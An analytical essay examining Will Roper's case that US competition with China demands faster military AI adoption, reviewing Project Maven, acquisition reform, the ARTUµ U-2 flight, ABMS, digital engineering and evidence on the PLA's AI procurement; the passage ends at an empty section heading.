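# Will Roper's argument that competition with China requires faster military AI adoption

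## Will Roper and the Pentagon buying system he set out to change

Will Roper is an American physicist who headed acquisition for the US Air Force from February 2018 to January 2021. Acquisition is how the US military sets requirements for its equipment and software, then funds, develops, tests, buys and maintains them. In speeches and interviews, mostly from those years, Roper argued that the United States would lose to China unless it adopted artificial intelligence (AI) and software much faster than this process allowed.

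Roper studied physics at Georgia Tech, took a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford and worked on missile defense before becoming founding director of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office in August 2012. The office looked for new military uses for systems that the government or private companies already had. In *Time is of the Essence*, an early 2019 interview with Airman Magazine, Roper recalled an early project in which engineers spent about $10 million reprogramming a Navy interceptor missile to strike ships. The office's yearly budget grew from $50 million to a requested $1.5 billion for 2018, according to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Dr. Will Roper*. As Air Force acquisition chief, he oversaw more than 550 programs and over $60 billion a year.

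Since leaving government he has worked mostly with companies, many of them in defense. By October 2022 he had briefly run a drone start-up, was advising the consultancy McKinsey and sat on the boards of seven start-ups and investment firms, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *The Honorable Dr. Will Roper*. He is now founder and chief executive of Istari Digital, which is backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, according to Georgia Tech's *William Roper Jr*. Istari sells tools for digital engineering, which means designing and testing a weapon in detailed computer models before building it. Albon (2024), in *Lockheed, Istari partner to demonstrate digital aircraft certification*, reported that Istari would use its platform to modify and certify an experimental Lockheed Martin drone, the X-56A. According to Smith (2026), in *Mark Ryland Joins Istari Digital as VP of AI*, the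 company has since hired a vice president of AI and is doing more AI work for defense and aerospace customers.

Roper now urges the Pentagon to build digital infrastructure and automate its certification, which is roughly what his company sells. His statements in office are better evidence of what he thought before he had that commercial interest.

### Project Maven

Roper's first attempt to bring modern AI into the military was Project Maven. He described its origins in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which published the transcript as *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). By the end of 2015, reading Google's and Microsoft's published work on image recognition had led him to believe that the same commercial algorithms could work for military missions. He asked the Pentagon's investment committee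 for $50 million to test the idea.

The committee had reason to be wary, because the military had tried automatic target recognition in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and by Roper's account every attempt had failed. Engineers had written the older recognition software line by line, whereas the new trial would use software that learns what to look for from a large set of example images. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the trial.

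In April 2017, Work signed a memo that turned the trial into a much larger effort, which is why many people date Maven from that year. Roper said more than 3,000 people eventually supported it. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, who had worked at the Pentagon's AI center, thought Maven's budget had peaked at about $500 million a year.

Maven continued, but Roper judged that it stalled because the military lacked the necessary data infrastructure. A company training an image model can keep its pictures on a network that all its engineers can reach and send improved models to users over the internet. Roper said the military had no equivalent of the internet. He compared the effort to wanting to read the *Odyssey* without having learned Greek. He made that comparison in 2024, when he had infrastructure to sell, but he had made the same point in office. In November 2019 he told the Defense Writers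 Group (2019), a forum where reporters question defense officials, that AI needs a digital infrastructure to run on and that none of the services had one.

### From requirement to fielding

In the traditional system, one process sets requirements, another allocates money and a third manages development and purchase. A major weapon goes through roughly these steps:

1. A service decides what it needs. Analysts look for a workable concept, turn the gap in capability into specific requirements and plan how to buy the system, as *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* describes this opening phase.
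2. The Pentagon finds room for the program in its budget, and Congress appropriates the money.
3. The program office invites bids and signs a contract. With the full paperwork of a traditional program, Roper told the Defense Writers Group, this takes an excellent office a year and most offices a year and a half.
4. The contractor develops the system, starting with prototypes and preliminary designs.
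5. Testers check it against its specification and then try it in realistic conditions. Other officials certify it, for example as airworthy.
6. The service buys the system in quantity and issues it to units. Major programs usually enter procurement after an approval called Milestone C, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Decades of maintenance may follow, and Roper put that at 70 percent of a program's budget.

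For the largest programs, the whole sequence takes more than a decade. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, puts the average expected time from program start to initial operational capability at just over 12 years. Initial operational capability usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programs that had already reached it took 11 years on average, and 17 others are expected to take about 12.4. The average excludes six programs with no current delivery date, and GAO expects it to rise.

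The 12-year figure covers the most expensive programs, such as submarines, aircraft carriers, aircraft and satellites, so it doesn't show how long the Pentagon takes to buy AI software. Since 2020 the department has had a separate route for software, which GAO left out of this review. The secretary of defense made it the preferred route in March 2025. The long timetable still matters for AI that has to run on a new aircraft or satellite, because the software cannot enter service before the machine does.

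Roper's complaint about slowness is now close to the official view. In December 2026, GAO's auditors repeated the 12-year average in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* and judged it too slow to keep pace with technology. The military services began rewriting their policies in 2025. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 created officials called portfolio acquisition executives, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. GAO found that the services' plans still did not fully adopt iterative development, in which a team builds a first version, learns from it and builds again.

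### Why the sequence suits AI badly

Most military software has followed the same order as the hardware, through a process called waterfall development. A team works in fixed stages, from full requirements to final delivery, with little change along the way, so it may deliver what users wanted several years earlier. Roper told Airman Magazine that when he arrived, operators were not using more than 40 percent of the software in some Air Force programs, though he said the number did not hold for the whole service.

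A more expensive case is the Next Generation Operational Control System, the ground system for GPS satellites. GAO reports that the Air Force acquisition executive recommended in late 2025 that the Pentagon cancel the program, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. In 2019, GAO had found that the program was neglecting user feedback and that its list of unresolved issues was growing.

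AI adds another difficulty, because a model can go out of date even when nobody's requirements have changed. For example, a surveillance aircraft might carry a model that recognizes mobile missile launchers. If the other side starts covering its launchers with a new kind of netting, the model could begin to miss them. Engineers would then have to collect and label pictures of the netted launchers, retrain the model and load the new version onto the aircraft, which might take a few days. But the aircraft's certificate covers the equipment and software that were on board when officials approved it. If the retrained model counts as a change to the aircraft, the program office may have to repeat tests and apply for approval again, and by then the netting may have changed too.

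Roper said in the CSIS interview that, under such rules, some critical classified programs had gone a decade without adding any new technology because their managers feared losing certification. Allen added that some aircraft builders use old computer chips stored in argon-filled bags, because manufacturers stopped making those chips long ago and the certificate doesn't cover newer ones. Roper expected each side in a future war to try to jam or fool the other's AI, learn what the other had done and retrain its own. He wanted the Pentagon to be able to issue new software within a day. In Ukraine, which he had visited several times, the update cycle was a couple of weeks, and he doubted that the Pentagon could attempt even that.

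The checks exist for a good reason. A model that has learned to recognize netted launchers may have become worse at telling launchers from fuel trucks, and only testing would show this. Roper accepted the need for testing in general. When reporters asked him in 2019 about faulty cargo locks on the KC-46 tanker aircraft, he answered that testers would not have found the fault without flying cargo. But he objected to the time and paperwork that each approval took, and to the habit of avoiding improvements in order to avoid the approval.

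### The methods Roper wanted instead

Roper took his remedies from commercial software companies and motor racing. One was agile development, which means building software in short cycles, releasing it often and correcting it based on what users report. He also often spoke of DevOps, a closely related approach in which coders work alongside the people who operate the software. One of his examples in Airman Magazine was Unified Platform, a set of cyber tools for all the military services. Its managers had planned to deliver something in four or five years. After switching to agile methods, they aimed for a first release in the spring of 2019 and another every quarter.

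Agile development produces more releases to approve, so it does not solve the certification problem by itself. Containerization helps with part of the problem. Engineers package a program with everything it needs to run separately from other software, so they can replace it or switch it off on its own. If the launcher-recognition model has its own container, engineers can update it without changing the software that flies the aircraft. Certifiers then have a much smaller change to examine, though they still have to decide whether the model works.

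Digital engineering is the equivalent for hardware. Roper's favorite example was Formula One, where he said teams build more than 1,000 "digital twins" per race. A digital twin is a computer model that matches a particular machine closely enough for engineers to test changes on it before making them. The team picks the best design at the last moment, builds it and feeds data from the real car back into the model. Roper planned to have competing manufacturers of new engines for the B-52 bomber test virtual versions against each other in a similar way before the Air Force chose one.

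He later pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because a racing team owns nearly all its designs, keeps them on one network and certifies many things itself. A military aircraft involves several companies that guard their designs from one another, a government certifier and several levels of secrecy. Istari is trying to get around these obstacles by letting data pass between organizations without being copied, and by turning the written standards that officials now check by hand into automatic software tests.

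### What he changed in office

Roper started by cutting paperwork. Section 804 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 let programs build prototypes without the usual documentation, and field equipment quickly if they could do so within five years. Roper used it widely, mainly because it left about a year more for design. He admitted that the law gave him almost no new power. Traditional programs could already skip unnecessary steps, he told Airman Magazine, but managers were more willing to do so once Congress had told them to. He also let lower-ranking officials approve program milestones, which raised the number who could do so from one to about 100.

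The Section 804 route has since had mixed results. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and that many of these struggled to produce anything troops could use. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. Reducing paperwork evidently saves much more time for programs whose technology is ready than for those that still have to develop it.

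Roper promoted what the Air Force calls software factories, teams of airmen and contractors who write code with its users and expect to release it within weeks. The best known are Kessel Run, which writes software for air operations centers, and Kobayashi Maru, which works on space operations. By November 2019, Roper counted about 30 software factory locations.

Roper wanted all the factories to work on one cloud service, Cloud One. He got the idea on a visit to Google, where staff told him the company had moved its development to the cloud because it could not otherwise update its search engine fast enough. AI followed once Google's data was in one place. Roper hoped the same would happen in the Air Force, which would have supplied what Maven had lacked. The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a plan to link the service's sensors, aircraft and commanders through shared data networks,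 was the battlefield half of the same project.

Roper was also concerned that small technology companies might run out of money while waiting for a Pentagon contract, which took three or four months at best. At the first Air Force Pitch Day, in New York in March 2019, companies presented their ideas in person and the Air Force paid the winners the same day by government credit card. About 80 to 90 percent of the companies there won contracts, because officials had screened the applications beforehand. Pitch Days and AFWERX, the Air Force's office for working with start-ups, connected 2,300 technology companies with military contracts, according to the Defense Innovation Board.

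Most of these contracts were small. At the pitch days of late 2019 they were usually capped at $750,000, paid from a research fund that Congress reserves for small businesses, although program offices could add their own money. Roper told the Defense Writers Group that the larger awards, which would carry a product into regular use, had no dedicated fund and depended on a program office being willing to pay. He hoped that private investment would persuade those offices to pay. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Experimenter* (2021), he said that private investors were putting in four dollars for every dollar from the Air Force. In the 2019 competition for larger awards, companies asked for $300 million and offered more than $1.1 billion in private money. But they needed private money to qualify, so that ratio does not show that the Air Force's contracts attracted the investment.

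## Roper's case that the United States loses to China without faster AI

Roper made his argument in pieces, mostly between November 2019 and January 2021. Put together, the pieces come to five premises:

1. China has the advantage in scale. On December 18, 2020, Roper told the Defense Writers Group (2020) that China had more people, a larger economy and more graduates in science and engineering.
2. Only agility can make up for scale. In a January 2021 press call, he said the only way to beat a Goliath of that size was "to have greater agility", according to Defense One's *Roper Makes His Pitch To Biden Team*.
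3. AI can cancel the advantage that American forces get from experienced operators. On December 14, 2020, at the Doolittle Leadership Center Forum, he said the best operator in the world could lose to a mediocre one with AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Flies with Artificial Intelligence as Its Co-Pilot*.
4. AI speeds up the development of AI, so a military that starts late may never catch up. He told the Defense Writers Group this on December 18, 2020, and called it the thing he feared most.
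5. The technology comes from commercial firms, and the old buying system cannot use it quickly. On December 7, 2020, he predicted that the Pentagon would find it could not win without AI, and could not use AI without changing how it worked with those firms, according to Aviation Today.

Roper concluded in the January call that "on paper, we're likely to lose" and that the Pentagon had not properly grasped this. He sometimes used "lose" to mean losing a war and sometimes to mean China replacing the United States as the leading power. His conclusion also depends on how well China's military uses AI, which none of the five premises covers.

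### China's advantage in scale

Roper said in January 2021 that "every single factor" of scale was against the United States. He was right about population, since China had about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 330 million. Whether he was right about the economy depends on how one converts Chinese prices into dollars.

At market exchange rates, American output in 2020 was about $21 trillion and China's was about $15 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, the Chinese economy was already about a sixth larger. Both gaps have grown since. The International Monetary Fund estimates that China's output in 2025 was a little under two-thirds of America's at market rates, but about a third larger at purchasing power parity.

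Purchasing power is usually a better guide to military strength than market exchange rates, because China pays its soldiers and shipyards at Chinese prices. Market rates matter more for goods it must import, such as advanced chips. In December 2026, a Washington consultancy concluded that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Such estimates also depend on how analysts convert prices, and one year's spending leaves out the equipment each side already owns.

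China produces more science graduates than the United States, but that lead doesn't reflect the graduates' quality or the foreign scientists who work for American companies. Chinese officials apparently still want more talent from abroad. They run more than 200 recruitment programs, aimed mainly at American research universities, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

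Roper's comparison also leaves out allies. The United States and its allies together have a much larger economy than China by either measure, though it is uncertain which allies would join a particular war. Roper told the Defense Writers Group that working closely with other air forces was a huge part of what made the US Air Force a deterrent.

### What agility can make up for

In his September 2020 speech *Disruptive Agility for a Disruptive World*, Roper drew on Amazon founder Jeff Bezos to argue that rivals eventually copy any good product, so the only lasting advantage is the ability to keep changing. A Chinese copy of an American fighter, for example, matters less if the Air Force is already building the next one. That December, Roper said deterrence would come to depend more on how quickly the military could field new systems than on any single weapon.

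This argument works best for software, because engineers can copy a better program to the whole force at almost no cost. It works less well for missiles and aircraft, which a military uses up and cannot replace with faster software updates. In September 2020 Roper predicted that future commanders would check their data and digital infrastructure before they counted their munitions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roper Argues for More Artificial Intelligence Collaboration, Funding*. But in the 2024 CSIS interview, Gregory Allen said that in his colleagues' war games of a conflict over Taiwan, American forces used up many of their munitions in the first week. He added that the F-35's manufacturers can build only about 150 a year.

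Roper agreed that production rate mattered and called it a lesson of the war in Ukraine. He said he could probably tell whether a country was in a winning position from its production rate, its costs and its cycle time, which is the time it takes to produce an improved version. Of these, only cycle time measures agility. Production rate and cost depend heavily on factories, and China has many. So by 2024 Roper no longer treated agility as a complete answer to scale, and he wanted the Pentagon to design cheap drones around factories that could mass-produce them.

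### Experienced operators against AI

Roper told the Defense Writers Group that many Pentagon meetings he had attended about rival technologies ended with someone saying that American operators' greater experience would decide the matter. He thought AI might be the first technology that experience could not overcome, because it makes decisions so quickly. At the Doolittle forum he warned against asking people to compete with a machine that could make "a million different decisions before a human can even read a display".

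The day after the forum, a U-2 spy plane flew a training mission with ARTUµ, an AI program trained on more than half a million simulated missions. ARTUµ controlled the radar and tactical navigation and searched for enemy missile launchers while the pilot watched for enemy aircraft. Roper said it did the job faster than people could and held up well against a computerized opponent. The flight showed that AI could take over one of a pilot's tasks, but it did not test whether a mediocre crew with AI would beat an excellent crew without it.

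Three days later, Roper gave reasons to doubt that AI would cancel out the advantage of experience. He called it "too fragile" to have full control while an adversary might be interfering with it. A program that masters chess or Go learns the rules by playing against itself, but war has no such clear rules, so an opponent would have many chances to mislead the program. He thought methods of deceiving AI might always beat it, in which case both sides would disrupt each other's systems and neither would have much to fear from the other's AI. Alternatively, there might be a long contest of countermeasures, which he called algorithmic warfare, and the better-prepared side could keep winning it, as in the contest between stealth aircraft and radar. In 2024 he still expected AI to be "very dupable" and wanted humans to stay involved for that reason.

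If deception usually wins, experienced operators become more valuable, because they have to carry on when the software fails. They would also matter in a contest of countermeasures. Roper expected pilots to develop an instinct for when to trust their AI, as they already have for stealth, and that instinct comes from practice. So AI seems more likely to change which experience counts than to make experience worthless. Roper allowed for some of this at the Doolittle forum when he said the mediocre operator could win with AI "on a good day".

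Some Chinese officers seem to hope that AI will help their military in the way Roper feared. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) report that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, sees AI that advises commanders as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University.

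### Whether a late starter can catch up

"You can't beat exponential curves," Roper said in December 2020. But exponential growth alone does not stop a late starter from reaching the level the leader has now. If two countries' AI doubles in ability every year and one country starts two years late, its AI will always have a quarter of the leader's ability. The absolute difference keeps growing, but the late starter reaches each level exactly two years after the leader.

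The late starter will keep falling further behind only if two more things are true. Each advance in the leader's AI must make the next one come sooner, and the late starter must be unable to save much time by learning from the leader. If it can buy the leader's chips, copy its methods or hire its researchers, it can skip some of the work and close the gap.

AI companies now routinely use AI to build AI, so Roper was right about the first step of the argument. It is still unclear whether this will speed up the leader enough to leave others permanently behind, and late starters have done fairly well so far.

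In November 2024, Roper said that the United States was behind in facial recognition in the early days of Maven, and that people in the Pentagon wondered how they would ever match China. By 2024, American companies led in generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. Roper called this a turnaround. His example shows that a country can fall behind in one kind of AI and still lead in the next. But it doesn't show that the United States caught up in facial recognition, where Probasco and colleagues still counted China as a leader in 2026.

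Language models are a better example of catching up within the same technology. American companies had a head start and better chips, but the Pentagon says Chinese developers narrowed the gap in 2024.

By 2024, Roper was also more hopeful about the wider competition. He said that China had focus and patience and the United States had neither, but he thought American markets, which had produced one generation of great companies after another, might let the country "reset the tables one more time with China". He had also mentioned the advantages of markets in 2020, so this was mainly a change of emphasis. Still, he would have little reason to expect another reset if he believed that late starters could never catch up.

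### Commercial firms and China's "nationalized" industry

Roper made the commercial part of his case at an Air Force event for space start-ups in San Francisco in November 2019, where he described innovation as "almost a battlefield", according to Breaking Defense's *Innovation IS The New Battlefield*. Chinese investors were looking for American start-ups to fund, and slow Pentagon contracts gave those companies a reason to take their money. He said the United States would lose if only billionaires could start "defense unicorns", meaning defense start-ups worth at least $1 billion.

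Roper said in his September 2020 speech that the Defense Department accounted for only 20 percent of American research and development, down from 80 percent in the Cold War. The older figure looks too high, because even the whole federal government's share peaked at about two-thirds, in the mid-1960s. But the department's share did fall, which supports his point that a military that buys only from defense companies misses most new technology.

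His argument is weaker when he compares this with China. He told the Defense Writers Group that China had a "nationalized industrial base", with nothing to stop any company's technology from reaching the military. The United States did have such barriers. Google left Maven in 2018 after its employees objected to the work, as Aviation Today noted, and faster contracts would not have changed their minds.

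But much of China's military AI comes from companies that the state does not openly own. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, although many had received equipment, staff, information or money from the state. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) later studied 2,857 public notices of AI contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Still, 11 of the 15 largest suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties.

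China also has barriers to new companies. Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests are open only to firms that have operated for at least three years, which would exclude many of the start-ups that Roper was trying to attract. The rule has exceptions, because some requests call for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. On this evidence, both militaries face obstacles in getting commercial technology, and Roper overstated how easy it was for China.

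### What China's military has bought and fielded

Xi Jinping has made the use of AI in military operations a top priority, according to RAND (2026). The best public evidence of what this means in practice is in the PLA's purchasing documents. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and examined those on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, to detect American ships and submarines, and to make and recognize deepfakes. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

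Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to finish. The PLA seems to be trying many ideas cheaply to see what works, much as Roper wanted the Air Force to do. If so, the United States cannot count on being more agile. But none of the requests was for a major weapons system, so it would be wrong to compare these deadlines with the 12 years that GAO found for the largest American programs.

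McFaul and colleagues counted 1,249 contract awards from May to December 2024, about a fifth more than the 1,039 in the same months of 2023. The awards that stated a value totaled $535.5 million over the two years, roughly what Allen thought Maven cost in its peak year. That total excludes classified contracts, so it is not enough to determine which country spends more on military AI.

Requests and contracts also do not show whether the software worked or whether any unit uses it. There is much less evidence on that. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed ground, air and underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade shows that the vehicles exist, but not how well they find targets or cope with jamming. The Pentagon's 2025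 report said the PLA was still experimenting with AI and writing its doctrine for "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for warfare in which AI is part of everything the force does. It also said drones and AI were appearing more often in PLA exercises. Most of that account concerns 2024, and the PLA may have progressed since then.

The PLA also has problems that better software may not fix. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman argue in *Peace Disease* (2026) that good equipment does not translate directly into success in war. Each PLA unit has a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow its decisions in combat, and recent purges have removed many senior commanders. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and striking unplanned targets. AI might help with that. They also describe faked training certificates and maintenance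 records, and an AI system that relied on those records would give commanders bad advice.

Jones and colleagues focused on the PLA's weaknesses because they thought other analysts had concentrated on its strengths. They also say that the PLA has improved in almost every area and that American forces would face serious difficulties in a war with China. Their work gives good reason to doubt that buying AI will quickly make the PLA effective, but it does not show that the United States can safely wait.

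### A lead in models and a lead in the field

American companies still make the strongest AI models, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind. The Pentagon judged that through 2024 China was behind the West in the most advanced graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train and run large models.

A lead of a few months in commercial models can easily disappear before the technology reaches a military unit. Suppose American models are six months ahead, but the US military takes three years to put a new model on an aircraft and the PLA takes two. The American aircraft carries a three-year-old American model. The Chinese aircraft carries a two-year-old Chinese model, which is about as good as an American model from two and a half years ago, so the Chinese aircraft has the better AI. The American lead survives only if the US military's extra delay in fielding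 models is shorter than the lead itself.

Much military AI consists of smaller programs that interpret radar signals or pictures, and a better chatbot does little for them if the military lacks suitable data. The PLA can also use some American technology. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and for Chinese language models trained on American hardware. They concluded that leading in commercial models does not guarantee that the US military will lead in using AI.

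Roper's case for faster adoption is strongest here. It requires only that the American military waste American companies' lead by taking too long to field AI, even if China is not larger in every respect and late starters can catch up. The main gap in the evidence is how long China's military takes to field AI, because the public documents give deadlines for suppliers but not the dates when units began using the software. The length of that delay could matter soon, since China, according to the Pentagon, expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In a war that soon, each side would depend mostly on AI that its forces already had or could add within months.

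## Whether faster buying produced usable military AI

Roper wanted his methods to shorten the delay between building a working model and a unit using it. The ARTUµ flight, ABMS and two aircraft designed largely on computers give some idea of whether his methods worked. Each quickly produced an impressive demonstration, but regular use came years later or not at all.

### ARTUµ

According to Curry, in *ACC’s U-2 Federal Laboratory rapidly integrates Platform One*, the five-person U-2 Federal Laboratory at Beale Air Force Base in California built ARTUµ and flew it 35 days after Roper challenged them to. The team started from MuZero, an algorithm published by Google's DeepMind that can learn a game without knowing the rules in advance, and turned the radar's work into a game. Kahn (2020) reported in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* that in simulated missions ARTUµ scored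 points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the enemy shot down the U-2.

In flight, ARTUµ decided when the radar should look for missile launchers and when for threats to the aircraft. The pilot flew the U-2, which carries no weapons. The pilot called the AI's role "very narrow", according to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020).

Roper compared the arrangement to a breaker box because the U-2's software gave ARTUµ control of the radar and switched off its access to other systems. He told the Defense Writers Group that this would have been impossible without containerization, since certifying the software as safe would have been a nightmare. Containerization limits the effects of a bad decision on other systems, but it doesn't improve the decision itself. ARTUµ could still have pointed the radar the wrong way and missed an approaching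 fighter.

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, objected that the pilot could not override ARTUµ's decisions about the radar. He told Kahn that the reconnaissance had helped select targets for a simulated missile strike, so letting software direct the attack would be only a small step. He also argued that operating at "machine speed" makes human oversight meaningless. An Air Force spokesman said the team had deliberately left out the override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Sharkey called this explanation disingenuous.

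Roper himself thought AI was still too easily tricked to fly such aircraft alone. The missing override probably did little harm on a training flight with an unarmed plane. Sharkey's point about speed is harder to answer, because a commander who insists on approving every decision gives up much of the speed Roper wanted from AI.

The test was also easier than a real mission because, according to Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications*, no adversary was using countermeasures designed to fool the AI. But ARTUµ lacked access to the passive receivers that often indicate where to point the radar, so it may have performed worse than it could have.

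Before leaving office, Roper said ARTUµ had a good chance of entering operations by about the summer of 2021, according to Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021). The Air Force still had to work out how to certify it for use outside a test. No public record appears to show that ARTUµ ever flew an operational mission. This doesn't prove that the Air Force dropped the program, since it might well keep such a mission secret. The Air Force wants to retire its last 23 U-2s in fiscal year 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Fleet, Half of A-10s Would Retire*, although a House spending bill would let it retire only two.

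The flight is weak evidence for acquisition reform because the laboratory worked outside the acquisition system. "There's no regulations; there's no rules," its leader, Major Ray Tierney, told Defense News. He planned to hand finished technology to the normal system at Milestone B, the approval that starts full development. A few skilled people built a prototype in five weeks because they were exempt from the usual process. They still faced certification, a problem nobody had solved when Roper left.

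### The Advanced Battle Management System

ABMS was a much larger investment, receiving $172 million through fiscal year 2020. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) found that the Air Force had started work without firm requirements, a plan for maturing the technology, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether it could afford the system. It was also unclear which offices had the authority to make decisions. GAO warned that programs without this groundwork are more likely to run late, cost more and have parts that don't work together. The Air Force accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.

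That September, the Air Force connected more than 40 aircraft and other platforms in an experiment. Five senior commanders shared one picture of the battlefield, and AI suggested responses to threats. At the end, a remote command brought down a mock cruise missile using weapons not normally used for that purpose, including a guided projectile from a howitzer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Roper said the system did in seconds what normally takes minutes or longer.

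Roper told a reporter in December that he "absolutely" agreed with GAO's criticisms. But he told the Defense Writers Group that nobody could have written the missing documents in April, because the military had no cloud, too few connections and no way to feed data to its software. The Air Force had spent the first year on 38 projects to build these things. It didn't have something definite enough to plan and buy until after the September experiment.

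This answer is fair on requirements, since a team building basic infrastructure may not know what its users will want. It is less convincing on cost, because the Air Force could have set a spending limit and said what it expected to show Congress before asking for more money, even if it didn't yet know what the finished network would look like.

Congress cut the requested ABMS funding by 47 percent. Todd Harrison, then a budget analyst at CSIS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that much of Roper's intent was sound but he had fallen short on implementation details and on explaining the analysis behind his decisions. Roper acknowledged that Congress was worried about how to oversee such an unusual program.

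In November 2020 Roper gave ABMS to the Rapid Capabilities Office, which also ran the B-21 bomber program. The first product was to be a pod for the KC-46 tanker that would pass new intelligence and orders to stealth fighters while they refueled. Roper wanted the pod in the field in 2021. In May 2021 it was still the only release the office had planned, according to Breaking Defense (2021). By early 2023 the Air Force expected prototypes of the first release in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*, a summary of a later audit. The funding cut may explain some of the delay, but it cannot explain why the first hardware was not ready after the 2020 experiments.

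Roper himself explained that the Air Force needs only a waiver with some restrictions to put new hardware on an aircraft for one experiment. Keeping it there for daily use requires full testing and certification, and the manufacturer needs a production line. None of that work begins while a program runs only experiments.

Software moved faster. By December 2020, air defense units in the eastern and western United States were using some ABMS programs, Roper said. One of the main projects that followed is a cloud-based system to replace older command software at American and Canadian air defense sites. It combines the sites' data into a single picture of the airspace and includes automated decision aids, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office.

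GAO eventually closed all four recommendations as implemented. The last took until 2025, when the Air Force produced a new cost estimate and explained that it would fund only short stages of development that fit its annual budget, and would change its priorities in response to users. Roper had wanted to build ABMS in much this way, and the auditors accepted his method once it came with the cost controls they had asked for. In August 2026, GAO raised the same issue with the Army, telling it to produce a detailed fielding schedule and a total cost estimate for its new battlefield network.

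### Aircraft designed on computers

Roper expected digital engineering to bring some of the speed of software development to hardware, though it does not produce AI by itself. His main evidence was the T-7A, a Boeing training jet. He told the Defense Writers Group that the jet's development had convinced him digital engineering was a "game-changing technology". Boeing and its partner Saab had taken the design to first flight in about three years, and Boeing had offered a price far below what the Air Force expected.

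The later stages of the T-7A program went badly. The Air Force originally planned to have the aircraft ready for initial use in 2024, but by 2025 it had moved the date to 2027. The ejection seat put some pilots at risk of injury, and engineers had to rework the flight control software after the aircraft became unstable at steep angles. Boeing recorded losses of more than $1 billion on the program in 2024 alone. The company had agreed to a largely fixed price, so the Air Force's bargain depended partly on Boeing paying for the overruns.

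Roper made even larger claims for the Next Generation Air Dominance fighter (NGAD). In September 2020 he announced that a full-scale demonstrator had flown in secret. He wanted the Air Force to buy new fighters in small batches and start another competition every six to eight years, instead of keeping one design for decades. He admitted that each aircraft would cost more to buy, but his team estimated that the Air Force would save more than the difference by replacing aircraft before they needed expensive maintenance and upgrades.

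Congress cut NGAD's requested funding by 13 percent and called for an independent Pentagon review. The Air Force later abandoned the plan for frequent competitions, and in 2024 it paused the program over its cost. In March 2025 it chose Boeing to build the fighter, now called the F-47, and it expects a first flight in 2028, at least eight years after the demonstrator flew. The F-22 first flew seven years after its prototype. The pause makes this an imperfect test of digital engineering, but so far there is no sign of the shorter timetable Roper promised.

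Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary from 2021 to January 2025, said in 2023 that people had overhyped digital engineering. He still thought it could cut a program's time and cost by about 20 percent, a useful saving but not the revolution Roper described. Roper had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if the approach failed, everyone would know because his teams would be late with their deliverables, and the T-7A is about three years late.

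### Speed becomes official policy

The Pentagon has since made faster buying its official policy. In 2025 it abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the slow process through which the services had agreed on requirements. It also replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related programs. In November it issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy for getting equipment to troops quickly.

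Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy in January 2026 that calls for an "AI-first" force. It says the military must reinvent how it works instead of just adding AI to its existing routines, and it tells officials to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of public release. Roper's goal of issuing new software within a day was more ambitious, but he was thinking mainly of wartime updates.

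These policies resemble what Roper asked for, but he may not have inspired them. Jake Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, wrote *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. He traces the policies to executive orders, bills in Congress and decades of earlier proposals, and never mentions Roper. He cites a 2011 Army history of acquisition reform since 1960, which found that successive studies had reached similar conclusions and led to only minor improvements.

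The new reforms could also fail to speed up development. GAO found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier changes meant to increase speed, which left development slow and linear.

### Which delays come from buying rules

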